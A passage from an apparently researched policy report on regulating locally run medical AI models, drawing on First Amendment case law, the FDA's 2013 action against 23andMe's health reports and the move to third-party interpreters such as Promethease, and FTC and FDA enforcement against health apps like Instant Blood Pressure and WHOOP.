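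Their American users can still object. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is a closer parallel to a model on a phone. Police had found obscene films in a man's home, and the Court held that a state could not punish him for having them at home, even though it could ban their sale.

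A law against asking MedPsy about a sore back would therefore almost certainly fail in the United States. A ban on possessing medical models, like Britain's offence for image generators, would also be at serious risk of being struck down. The Supreme Court allowed states to ban possession of child abuse images in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), but it reasoned that demand for the images harms the children in them, which doesn't apply to medical advice.

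This protection doesn't automatically extend to suppliers. Two years after *Stanley*, the Court held in *United States v. Reidel* that the right to keep obscene material at home did not give anyone a right to sell it. Medical advice isn't obscene, so a supplier of a medical model would have a better case than Reidel had. Still, a court could follow *Reidel* and protect the person asking about warfarin while leaving Tether or the app maker open to regulation.

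### Is publishing a model's weights protected?

Lawyers who defend open-weight models often start with the encryption cases of the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and in practice posting it online counted as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held the licensing system unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

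*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The judges limited their decision to source code and said that much software surely isn't expressive. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor sued over programs he wanted to post for his course. Another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but said the government could regulate what code does if the regulation passed intermediate scrutiny.

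The government won on that basis the following year in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs and not any idea it conveyed.

Weights look more like the functional part of a program than the expressive part. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's method works from his code, but nobody can work out MedPsy's answers about warfarin by reading its four billion numbers. People download weights to run them, though researchers also study them to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check their results. That gives a university laboratory a better free-speech claim than a company that ships the same file inside a symptom app.

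The more important difference is that the DVD program unlocked a disc whether or not anyone understood it, while a medical model injures someone only if that person reads its output, believes it and acts on it. A government that restricted the weights to prevent this would be restricting them because of the content of the text they might produce, which makes the rule look content-based. Publishers could also cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A burden on the materials used to produce speech can therefore violate the First Amendment even if those materials aren't speech themselves.

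Files can spread before courts settle such arguments, as happened with plans for printable guns. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted plans for a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Citing the same export rules that had covered encryption, the State Department then told the company to take the files down. The company complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

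Defense Distributed sued in 2015 to be allowed to repost its gun files. The next year, an appeals court refused to let it do so during the case, and avoided ruling on whether the files were speech. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and allowed publication, and the files went back online for a few days before Washington and other states got a court order blocking them. The order covered posting on the internet, so the company started selling the files to Americans on USB drives by mail. A 2020 rule requires a licence to post gun files online if they are ready for a machine to use, which suggests how a government might try to distinguish model weights from research papers about them.

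Robert Lasnik, the judge who issued the 2018 order, knew that copies were circulating. He still thought the order was worthwhile, because a file that people have to search for in obscure places is less dangerous than one on a well-known site. Medical models are probably also less dangerous when they are harder to find, although the extra effort might keep someone from getting a correct warning about combining two drugs.

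Free-speech law also limits the informal pressure officials can put on a host. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not threaten companies to make them cut off a speaker. An FDA official could ask Hugging Face to remove MedPsy but couldn't threaten the company with an unrelated investigation if it refused. Apple and Google can reject medical apps for their own reasons, since the First Amendment restrains only the government.

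### Why false claims are easier to punish

A government can regulate what a company says about its model much more freely than it can regulate the model's output. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court set out the usual test for advertising. Misleading advertisements get no protection. A state can restrict truthful ones if it has a substantial interest, the rule directly serves that interest, and the rule is no broader than necessary.

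Rules against false credentials, such as California's AB 489 and the law behind Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, therefore have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Courts can also apply them without settling the hardest question in the *Garcia* case, whether a chatbot's words are speech. If the words aren't speech, the company has no free-speech defence when its chatbot gives a false licence number. If they are, a lie about credentials that persuades people to use a service is close to fraud, which has never had much protection.

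A state can also require a company to disclose facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine, but the requirement can't be too burdensome. In *NIFLA*, the Court also struck down a California rule that made unlicensed pregnancy clinics state that they had no licence, in large type and in as many as 13 languages, even on advertisements that said almost nothing else. A short notice when a health app opens would be much easier to defend than a long warning attached to every answer.

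The FDA's rules on intended use fall between restrictions on a seller's claims and restrictions on a model's content. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), an appeals court allowed the agency to treat a seller's health claims as evidence that a product was a drug. Similar reasoning would let the FDA use Tether's promise of "clinical-grade AI" as evidence that MedPsy is a medical device. But if the agency then required approval before Tether could offer the model, Tether's American distributors could argue that the government was licensing speech before publication. They would cite *Chiles* to argue that labeling the model a device doesn't change this. The FDA could reply that Gorsuch stressed that Chiles used no medical devices, though he probably wasn't thinking of software that writes sentences. The agency also can't rely on a very long tradition of requiring such approval, because Congress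 only began requiring it for medical devices in 1976.

Lawsuits after an injury also avoid much of the free-speech problem. Gorsuch distinguished malpractice claims from Colorado's law because a patient has to prove that careless advice caused an actual injury, which leaves more room for speech. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lung. OpenAI may still raise the First Amendment, but the pastor is seeking compensation for one injury, and a ruling for him wouldn't forbid chatbots to discuss chest pain.

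### Proportionality in Europe

European governments have more freedom to impose such restrictions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive and impart information, but expressly allows restrictions that protect health if they have a basis in law and are proportionate. Judges weigh a rule's benefit against the speech it suppresses, without a strong presumption against content-based rules. Courts would probably uphold a requirement to test a symptom checker before selling it. An order to remove every medical model from Hugging Face would be much harder to justify, given what researchers would lose.

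The European Court of Human Rights has also considered a ban on information that people could get elsewhere. In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), Irish courts had barred two counselling services from telling pregnant women how to contact abortion clinics in Britain. The Court found the ban disproportionate. The ban applied to every woman whatever her circumstances, it had put some women's health at risk by delaying their abortions, and women could still find the clinics in magazines and telephone directories. A company challenging an order against MedPsy could similarly argue that people can get copies from other sites.

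## What happened when the FDA stopped 23andMe's health reports?

American regulators have already tried to restrict a medical product that is almost entirely information. In 2013 the FDA made 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to the public, stop telling new customers what their genes might mean for their health. But those customers could still download their data and pay a website $5 to interpret it.

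### The warning letter

23andMe's customers bought a $99 kit and mailed in a saliva sample. A laboratory then read their DNA at hundreds of thousands of points where people often differ. The company compared each customer's versions at these points, called variants, with published research and reported on ancestry, traits such as earwax type, and health.

On 22 November 2013, the FDA sent 23andMe its warning letter, *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013), objecting to health reports on 254 diseases and conditions. It cited 23andMe's own website as evidence that the service was a medical device. The site promoted the reports as a "first step in prevention" and told customers they could act on them to reduce serious diseases such as diabetes and breast cancer.

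Two kinds of report worried the FDA most. One covered variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, some of which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A woman who got a false positive might have preventive surgery she didn't need, and one who got a false negative might ignore a real risk. The other kind predicted how customers would respond to drugs, including warfarin. A customer who trusted a wrong result might change the dose without asking a doctor and suffer a blood clot or serious bleeding.

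The FDA complained that 23andMe hadn't shown that its tests worked, despite more than 14 meetings and conference calls and hundreds of emails since 2009. The agency didn't name any injured customers. The company had applied for clearance of several reports in 2012 but never sent the extra information the FDA asked for, and it hadn't been in touch since May. Meanwhile, it had begun advertising on television. The FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately and threatened seizure, a court order and fines.

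### What 23andMe stopped and what it kept

On 5 December, 13 days after the FDA's letter, 23andMe announced that new customers would get no health reports (Olena, 2013, *23andMe Steps Back*). Customers who had bought a kit before the date of the letter kept access to their reports, and later buyers could ask for a refund. 23andMe went on selling ancestry reports and supplying raw data, a file that lists the customer's variants without explaining them.

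The health reports came back gradually, after 23andMe had shown the FDA that each type was accurate and that ordinary customers could understand it.

| Date | What the FDA authorised | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | A test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder | Concerns the risk to future children, not to the customer |
| April 2017 | Risk reports for ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's | No BRCA report |
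| March 2018 | A report on three BRCA variants | Leaves out thousands of other variants in the same genes |
| October 2018 | Reports on 33 variants that affect how the body processes some medicines | No prediction of whether a medicine will work or cause side effects |

23andMe relaunched its service with the first carrier reports in October 2015. The FDA's 2017 decision was the first to cover customers' own risk of disease, but Kwon, in *FDA OKs Marketing of DTC Genetic Health-Risk Tests*, notes that it excluded tests such as BRCA that might lead people to take preventive action. The FDA later authorised a BRCA test, as Citeline reports in *US FDA Greenlights First Direct-To-Consumer Cancer-Risk Test*, and reports on medicines, as Open Minds describes in *FDA Authorizes 23andMe Direct-To-Consumer Pharmacogenetic Reports*. The FDA now lets a company add most new risk reports without a fresh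 review once it has authorised the company's first, but it still reviews every consumer test that concerns drugs.

Someone who bought a kit in December 2013 therefore had to wait more than three years for 23andMe to tell them their risk of Alzheimer's. Such a delay could matter a great deal to some people. Science News' *What consumer DNA data can and can’t tell you about your risk* describes Lara Diamond, who took the test mainly to find relatives and got her results shortly before the FDA's letter. They showed a dangerous BRCA2 variant, although she knew of no breast cancer in her family. A scan then found a tumour too small to show up on a mammogram. If she had bought the kit a few months later, 23andMe would not have warned her.

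### A $5 report from Promethease

Meg DeBoe, a blogger and children's author, bought her 23andMe kit too late for the health reports and was disappointed to get only ancestry results, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Personal genomics Wiki databases are next target for regulators*, an extract from a 2014 magazine article. She paid $5 to upload her raw data to a website called Promethease, and within minutes had a report sorting her genes into "Bad news" and "Good news". Tens of thousands of other people were using Promethease and similar sites.

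The idea was easy to find. On 6 December 2013, the day after 23andMe's announcement, a commenter on the technology forum Slashdot (2013) suggested that a testing company could supply only the raw data and let someone else generate the report, and gave Promethease as an example.

Promethease already existed when the FDA sent its letter. Greg Lennon, a geneticist, and Mike Cariaso, a programmer who works with biological data, started a public database called SNPedia in 2006. Each entry summarises what researchers have published about one variant. Promethease looks up each variant from a customer's file in SNPedia and lists the matching entries. It doesn't test DNA itself, and Lennon told Science News that this was why it could report things that 23andMe could not.

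The raw data didn't have to come from a health test either. AncestryDNA and Family Tree DNA sold tests for tracing relatives, and their customers could download similar files. The broadcaster KQED published a guide to turning ancestry data into health data with Promethease. A company could therefore make no medical claims and still supply the genetic data for a medical report, much as the maker of a general chat app can make no medical claims while its users ask about warfarin.

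### Could it run on the user's own computer?

Promethease began as a Windows program, and its makers later released Mac and Linux versions. SNPedia's *Promethease/Desktop* says that a free report took about 16 hours to run. Linux users could pay $9 for a faster one, but the makers deliberately charged less for the web version, which became the main way to use Promethease. The desktop program was not quite as independent as a local model, since it seems to have fetched SNPedia entries over the internet while it ran.

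The makers have since abandoned the desktop program because it could match users with the wrong genetic variant. DNA has two strands, and a laboratory can read a variant from either one, but older versions of the program sometimes confused the two. The makers corrected many of these errors on the website but not in the desktop version. They now describe the desktop version as unreliable, but someone who still has an old copy may never see that warning.

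Nelson (2018), in *Third‐party interpretation of personal genetic data*, examined 23 tools that interpreted raw DNA files and found four that analysed them entirely on the user's machine. One of these, Interpretome, could estimate a user's risk of some diseases and response to some drugs. It began as a set of exercises for a class at Stanford University, and the teaching assistants built a web version because students had trouble running the original scripts. The professor who founded the course told Nelson that it had never occurred to them to keep the tool private.

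Anyone can now do the same on a phone. Genomapp, an app on Apple's App Store, reads a raw data file and lists health associations without sending the file to a server. Allelix, a free open-source program for computers, needs an internet connection only once, to download its reference databases. Privacy is the main selling point of both, and people have good reason to care about it. 23andMe declared bankruptcy in March 2025 and sold the data of more than 15 million people to a non-profit organisation that its founder had created (Ram, Prince and colleagues, 2025, *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*).

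### What the FDA did about the interpreters

The FDA never publicly treated Promethease as it had treated 23andMe. One developer told Nelson that he and his colleagues had asked the agency why Promethease was acceptable and 23andMe was not. He summed up the reply as "it's on our radar, but we really don't have a policy right now."

In *Who's on third?*, Guerrini, Wagner and colleagues (2019) examined four federal agencies that might regulate such services and found that all four still lacked an official position in August 2019. They concluded that federal powers over the services were limited but might be adequate if the agencies clarified and used them. In *Regulation of Polygenic Risk Score*, more than ten years after the warning letter, Park and Cohen still found no public FDA policy on interpretation software, except an indication that software making no claims about treating disease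 falls outside the agency's authority. They add that firms often avoid regulation by presenting their reports as general wellness products.

The FDA has been somewhat firmer about drugs. In November 2018 it warned the public about unapproved genetic tests that claimed to predict how a person would respond to a drug, and RAPS's *FDA warns against use of unapproved genetic tests* reports that the warning also covered software programs. The FDA later contacted several firms that marketed such tests. But SNPedia's page for Promethease offers a sample report on the risks of statins, which are common cholesterol drugs, so unreviewed information of this kind is still easy to get.

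The FDA had legal reasons to hesitate. Nelson concluded that device rules may not fit these tools well and that the First Amendment may limit what the agency can do. Half of the ten developers she interviewed denied that they interpreted anyone's DNA. They said they only put a user's variants next to published research, which one called a "bridge to the literature". That defence is reasonable for a plain list of studies but less convincing for a report that labels some of the user's genes as bad news. Nelson saw no sharp boundary between presenting research and interpreting DNA, partly because some SNPedia entries recommend what to do.

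The FDA's silence still led some developers to limit their tools. One, unsure what the agency would allow, left out health information and reported only "fun traits". Another offered only wellness information for similar reasons. Vague rules can therefore deter cautious developers, while people who want health information turn to less cautious ones.

### How many people went around the rule?

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services*, for which Wang, Cahill and colleagues (2017) ran a survey in May and June 2016. They recruited respondents through paid advertisements on Facebook and Twitter and posts on Reddit, including in a Promethease forum. Of 478 people who had taken a consumer DNA test, 321 had used another service to interpret their raw data.

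Among those 321 people, 81% had used Promethease and 73% had used more than one service. Only 5% had asked a clinician for advice beforehand, and 30% showed the results to one afterwards. The 30% figure is less worrying given that many people mainly wanted to trace their ancestors. Of those mainly interested in their own health, 47% showed the results to a clinician, compared with 9% of those interested only in ancestry.

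Some users clearly moved from a restricted product to one that the rules do not reach, which is called displacement. DeBoe is an example, and Wang and colleagues note that demand for interpretation services grew after the FDA's letter. But their survey can't show how many users moved, because people who read a forum about Promethease are more likely to have used it than the average 23andMe customer. Some customers also used Promethease before November 2013 to learn more than 23andMe told them, and nobody ran the same survey then for comparison. Some of the 321 would probably have used it even if the FDA had done nothing.

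Nelson's larger survey has the same weakness. She recruited 1,137 customers of testing companies through social media and found that 89% had downloaded their raw data. Of those, 94% had used at least one interpretation tool and 63% had used Promethease.

A rough comparison suggests that most customers didn't use such sites. The magazine article about DeBoe put the number of users in the tens of thousands in late 2014, and 23andMe reached a million customers in June 2015. Many of those customers had bought their kits before the letter and still had their health reports, so the share using the sites would be higher among customers without reports, though nobody seems to have measured it.

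In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 93% of users were happy that they had analysed their data, and 81% were satisfied with the information. Their comments were more mixed. One person learned from Promethease that they had a BRCA1 mutation and chose preventive surgery. Another realised that a statin was causing their aching legs, stopped taking it with their doctor's agreement, and got better. A third person complained of being "more confused than ever". People with less education were more satisfied, possibly because they were less aware of the reports' limits, so high satisfaction is weak evidence that the reports were accurate.

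### How often was the raw data wrong?

*False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) covers 49 patients whose clinicians had asked a medical laboratory to check a variant from a consumer test. The samples arrived between January 2014 and December 2016, when 23andMe was offering few or no health reports. The laboratory could not find 17 of the 43 variants it checked (40%). All but one of the 17 were in genes linked to cancer.

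The 40% figure applies only to positive results that a clinician thought worth checking, not to every entry in a raw data file. Clinicians may be more likely to check a result that surprises them, such as a cancer variant in someone with no family history, and surprising results are more often mistakes. For about half the patients, the laboratory had only a clinician's note of the original result, so copying errors could explain some of the failures. All eight researchers worked for Ambry Genetics, which did the checking and makes money when doctors order tests to confirm consumer results.

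Even a very accurate test for something rare can produce many false alarms. If one person in 1,000 carries a variant and the test gives the wrong answer for one person in 1,000, then among 100,000 customers it would correctly flag about 100 carriers and wrongly flag about 100 other people. About half of the positive results would be wrong, even though the test is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who searches a raw data file for thousands of rare variants is therefore quite likely to find a false alarm.

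The study's details support the FDA's cautious approach better than the headline figure does, though the sample was small. Ambry confirmed all 13 results involving the three BRCA variants most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, the same variants that the FDA later allowed 23andMe to report, in 2018. The other 12 BRCA results were false alarms, because Ambry could not find the variant in eight cases and classed it as harmless in the other four.

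Tandy-Connor told Science News that the interpretation services were not to blame for variants that weren't there, because they only analysed the file they received. Other mistakes were in the interpretation. Testing companies or interpretation services had labelled eight variants as increasing risk, but Ambry classed seven of them as harmless and the eighth as uncertain. One of the harmless variants, in BRCA2, appears in about a quarter of copies of that gene in the general population.

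Lennon objected that publicising the 40% figure could do harm, since people with a real mutation might assume their result was a false alarm and never have it checked. Tandy-Connor thought most people would follow up. Neither offered evidence. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, fewer than half of even the people most interested in their health had shown their results to a clinician, though some of the others may not have had worrying results.

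False alarms can lead to needless treatment, as the FDA feared. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* mentions people who believed, because of a consumer test, that they or their child had a potentially fatal heart condition, and in some cases surgery or other medical action followed. Nobody has counted such cases before and after the FDA's letter, so it isn't clear whether the letter reduced the total or only changed where people got their wrong results.

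An authorised report can also falsely reassure people. *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* estimated that a test limited to the three BRCA variants would miss 10% of harmful BRCA variants in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. In everyone else, it would miss more than 90% of important genetic findings about cancer risk.

### Is a DNA file like a model file?

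23andMe supplied a file that most customers couldn't understand, and someone else's program turned it into medical information. A local model is similar in that one developer supplies a file of weights and another supplies the chat app. In both cases, each supplier can say the other is responsible. Testing companies warned customers not to use raw data for medical purposes, and Lennon could say that he only supplied the literature.

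Unlike a local model, a DNA file contains no medical knowledge, only one person's variants. The information about disease came from SNPedia and Promethease, so a regulator who wanted to stop it would have known whom to contact. A local model's medical knowledge is in its weights, and the user can replace the chat app with any of dozens of others. The FDA left Promethease alone even though it was an easier target than a general chat app would be.

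The bigger difference is that users depended on a laboratory. A customer could run an interpretation program at home but could hardly read their own DNA there, so every new user first had to send saliva to a testing company. This gave the FDA a physical point of control, which it chose not to use fully. It could have pressed the few large companies to stop releasing raw data, which would have cut off the supply of new files. But this would also have hurt people searching for relatives, a large part of the market. In Nelson's survey, 84% of those who downloaded their data had used GEDmatch, a genealogy site.

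MedPsy has no such bottleneck. Anyone can use a copy of the same model, which costs almost nothing to make, whereas a DNA file is useful only to the person it came from. A rule against local models would therefore be easier to get around than the FDA's action against 23andMe, even if the agency tried much harder to enforce it.

23andMe also had a strong reason to cooperate, because it needed the FDA's permission to sell health reports again. The maker of a commercial health app might respond the same way if the FDA offered it a realistic route to approval, but a volunteer who gives away a model has no sales to regain and so lacks this reason to cooperate.

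Convenience may limit displacement more than the law does. Promethease offered a free run that took 16 hours on the user's own computer, or a $5 report within minutes on the web, and users preferred the web version. Many people might likewise prefer a good cloud service to a local model, provided regulators let the service answer their questions. But a local model on a phone can already answer in a minute or two, so it doesn't have the long wait that made the desktop version of Promethease so unattractive.

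## What did action against unapproved health apps achieve?

Health apps are a closer parallel to local models than 23andMe is, because an app often needs only the buyer's phone, while every new 23andMe customer needed the company's laboratory. Since 2011, two American agencies have acted against apps that claimed to treat acne, spot skin cancer or measure blood pressure. They usually got the sellers to change their claims, but often only after thousands of people had bought the app.

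The agencies work under different laws. The FDA can act against a medical device that lacks the authorisation it needs, even if the device works. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, acts when a seller's claims are false or lack good evidence. It doesn't approve products, and it doesn't have to decide whether an app is a medical device.

### Treating acne with a phone screen

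The FTC's first cases over health claims for apps, in September 2011, concerned AcneApp and Acne Pwner. Both displayed coloured light that supposedly treated acne, and users held the phone's screen next to their skin for a few minutes a day. AcneApp's sellers cited a study in the *British Journal of Dermatology* and said that blue and red light reduced blemishes by 76%. The FTC alleged that the study did not prove that light from a phone had this effect. The agency counted about 11,600 downloads of AcneApp, at $1.99 each, and 3,300 of Acne Pwner, at 99 cents.

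The sellers agreed to stop making such claims without scientific evidence, but admitted no violation. AcneApp's sellers had to pay $14,294, roughly three-fifths of what their customers would have spent, and Acne Pwner's had to pay $1,700.

The Hospitalist reports that both apps had left the stores months earlier, and that the *New York Times* had written about AcneApp in late 2009. The settlements bound only the sellers of these two apps. MobiHealthNews' *US regulators remove two acne medical apps* found five other acne-light apps still in Apple's store. One of them, Acne Away, had once cited the same study, and its maker now claimed that the iPad's bigger screen made that version 113% more effective.

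### Checking moles for cancer

An app that wrongly rates a mole as harmless could delay treatment for cancer, which is a more serious harm than losing a dollar or two on a useless acne app. In February 2015 the FTC announced cases against the sellers of two mole apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and answered some questions, and the app rated the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence that these ratings were accurate.

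MelApp's seller had to give up $17,963, and Mole Detective's original developer, Kristi Kimball, had to give up $3,930. The settlements also barred them from claiming that an app could detect melanoma unless they had tested it on people in a clinical study.

Mole Detective was harder to deal with because a British company, L Health, had taken over its marketing in August 2012 and added versions such as Mole Detect Pro. L Health lost its case by default in May 2015. Its owner, Avrom Lasarow, settled that August and accepted a ban on unsupported health claims. The order included a $58,623 judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend because he couldn't pay. Mondaq's *Marketer to Pay $58K to FTC for Allegedly Deceptive Mobile Apps* (2015) reports US sales of more than $50,000 in 2012 and 2013, or about 10,000 copies at $4.99 each.

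One of the five commissioners, Maureen Ohlhausen, voted against all these actions. Happi's *FTC Cracks Down on Melanoma Detection Apps* (2015) quotes her dissent, in which she argued that the advertisements never presented the apps as a substitute for a dermatologist. She saw little reason to think customers expected the apps to be as accurate as a dermatologist. The majority disagreed, but both sides were arguing about what the advertisements implied. Advertising for a general app such as Google's AI Edge Gallery would contain much less for them to dispute.

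### A blood pressure app with 148,000 downloads

Instant Blood Pressure is the best-documented case. Its maker, Aura Labs, which traded as AuraLife, promised customers a way to "measure blood pressure with just your phone", in words the FTC later quoted. The user covered the phone's camera with a finger and held the phone against their chest. *User experience of instant blood pressure* (Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports that people downloaded the app more than 148,000 times between June 2014 and July 2015. On 156 days it was among the 50 most downloaded apps in Apple's whole store.

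Plante's team at Johns Hopkins University had tested the app's accuracy on 85 adults, comparing it with a validated arm-cuff monitor. They measured each person twice with each device (Healio, 2016). When a person's blood pressure was high (at least 140/90), the app showed a reading below that level 78% of the time. This is a share of readings, although news reports often described it as nearly four in five people. The app's upper number differed from the monitor's by about 12 points on average.

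KQED's *Researchers Find Blood Pressure App Highly Inaccurate* reports that AuraLife called the study's method faulty and that the lead researcher defended the method. The FTC also alleged that the app was much less accurate than a blood pressure cuff, but it brought its case after the study appeared, so its allegation may not independently confirm the study's finding.

The app carried a disclaimer that it was for "recreational" use only. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Consumers Beware* (2018) describes an analysis of 261 ratings and reviews, in which 24 people said they used the app for medical purposes. Eleven were managing treatment for high blood pressure, and one was monitoring their blood pressure after a heart transplant. Reviewers aren't typical users and many don't explain why they use an app, so the reviews don't show how many of the 148,000 downloads led to medical use. But some of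 the people most at risk from a wrong reading used the app for medical purposes despite the disclaimer.

Reviewers gave the latest version an average of four stars out of five. To find out why people liked such an inaccurate app, Plante and colleagues asked 81 of their participants to guess their blood pressure before using it. People whose reading was well above their guess enjoyed the app less than those whose reading was close to it, but they were about as likely to think it accurate. The researchers suggest that falsely reassuring readings may have helped the app sell. The study was small and participants used the app only briefly, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, ratings would also be a poor guide to local models, since a model that told worried people they were fine might be popular too.

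The app disappeared from Apple's store on 30 July 2015, for reasons never made public. Existing copies still worked in August and September, when Plante and colleagues tested them on iPhones. The FTC announced its settlement in December 2016, about 16 months after the app left the store.

The settlement barred Aura from making health claims without scientific evidence. It also dealt with a five-star review that the company's co-owner had posted without revealing his connection to the company. Inside Privacy's *Blood Pressure App Settles FTC Deception Charges* adds that Aura must report on its compliance for ten years. The order included a judgment of $595,945, close to the app's total sales, but the FTC again suspended it because the defendants couldn't pay. AuraLife (2016) called the settlement a win, noting that it had admitted no fault and paid nothing. It also said it had a newer blood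 pressure product for smartphones.

### A urine test and a fitness band

The FDA acted much sooner in two other cases. Biosense Technologies, a Mumbai company, began selling uChek on 26 April 2013. The app used an iPhone's camera to read urine test strips, which change colour to show levels of glucose and other substances. The FDA wrote to Biosense 25 days later, explaining that the strips needed new clearance to be read by a machine, and that the phone and app together were such a machine. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Scrutinizes Mobile Medical App* (2013) stresses that this was not a warning letter. The FDA asked why Biosense thought it needed no clearance, but didn't accuse the company of breaking the law.

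Publicity probably explains much of the speed. MedCity News reported that Biosense's co-founder had demonstrated uChek in a TED talk and that the app had come up at congressional hearings. It also found the app still on sale after the FDA's letter. Citeline's *Biosense Modifies Urinalysis App To Comply With FDA* reports that the FDA wrote after a trade publication examined the app's legal status. In July, Biosense released a version without some of the tests and said it was applying for clearance of the full version. The FDA therefore got a foreign company to change its product without formally accusing it, though Biosense, like 23andMe, wanted permission to sell in the United States.

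WHOOP, a Boston company that makes fitness bands, resisted. In May 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The FDA met with the company twice that month and sent a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), on 14 July. The agency objected to WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights", but it mainly argued that the feature was a medical device by design, regardless of WHOOP's disclaimers, because estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It added that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

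This argument resembles the one Martin and Peile make about ChatGPT Health, and it has similar difficulties. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, points out that bathroom scales would also be medical devices by this reasoning, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. She also criticises the FDA for not saying how many people had misused the feature or how it knew about the misuse. The agency worried that a falsely low reading could lead someone to delay treatment. Instant Blood Pressure shows that this can be a real danger, but the FDA cited no test showing that WHOOP's estimates were wrong.

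WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported, and it stayed on sale. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products to allow some blood pressure estimates. Karow found that WHOOP had removed the words "medical-grade" from the feature's description. The company also told MedTech Dive that it had moved the boundaries on the feature's dial so that users wouldn't mistake it for a clinical classification. The FDA said in *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, that it didn't intend to enforce device rules against the modified feature.

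### How late, and at what cost?

| Product | Legal basis | Time from launch to public action | Known use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcneApp and Acne Pwner | FTC: unsupported claims | Nearly two years or more for AcneApp | About 14,900 downloads | Claims barred, $15,994 to pay |
| MelApp | FTC: unsupported claims | Three to four years | No figure | Claims barred, $17,963 to pay |
| Mole Detective | FTC: unsupported claims | Three years | About 10,000 sales or more | Claims barred, $3,930 to pay, $58,623 suspended |
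| Instant Blood Pressure | FTC: unsupported claims | Two and a half years | Over 148,000 downloads | Claims barred, $595,945 suspended |
| uChek | FDA: possible device without clearance | 25 days | No figure | Reduced version, plan to seek clearance |
| WHOOP's blood pressure feature | FDA: device without authorisation | About two months | No figure | Wording and dial changed, case closed |

The FDA's first step is easier because it can ask a company for proof of authorisation without first showing that the product doesn't work, whereas the FTC has to examine the evidence behind each claim. The difference in speed is also smaller than it appears in the table, because an FDA letter opens a dispute, while the FTC usually announces a case after investigating it, and often after the seller has agreed to settle. The WHOOP case, for example, took 11 months to close after the FDA's warning letter.

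The FTC's orders required the sellers to pay only $37,887 in total and suspended another $654,568. A seller who expected a similar result might decide that a false claim was worth the risk, especially if the company would have no money left by the time the FTC acted. The bans on future claims may matter more, because the FTC can seek further penalties from anyone who breaks one.

### Did similar apps disappear?

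Similar apps remained on sale after the acne cases, and dubious blood pressure apps remained available after the action against Aura. In 2024 Science Feedback's *Only certified medical devices should be used to measure blood pressure* responded to a Facebook post that promoted phone apps as a replacement for the cuff. It found that many apps had claimed to measure blood pressure without enough evidence that they could.

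Nobody seems to have counted such apps before and after a case, so it isn't clear how many sellers the FTC deterred. Johns Hopkins Medicine noted in 2018 that many medical apps were still available, some with up to a million downloads, but didn't say how many were inaccurate or needed authorisation. Freyer and colleagues listed 16 unapproved AI health products, which shows that such apps are easy to find, but not how common they are.

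### Action against AI health apps

The FDA has continued to pursue AI products with explicit medical claims. It inspected SeniorLife Technologies in March 2025 and sent the company a warning letter that August (FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies Inc* (2025)). The company's app used AI to predict falls and detect early Alzheimer's disease, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, warns developers that words such as "detect", "predict" and "screen" can be enough for the FDA to consider software a medical device.

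The FTC also expects the same quality of evidence from AI companies as from other advertisers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI-Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* describes the FTC's doubts about a study behind HeHealth's app. Four of the study's five authors worked for HeHealth or were its paid consultants.

SeniorLife's app was built for particular assessments and wasn't a general chatbot. Mondaq's *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* contrasts the FDA's inaction on medical chatbots with state lawsuits and new state laws. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI still resembles the app cases, because it concerns a chatbot's false claim to be a licensed doctor.

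### A model without a medical claim

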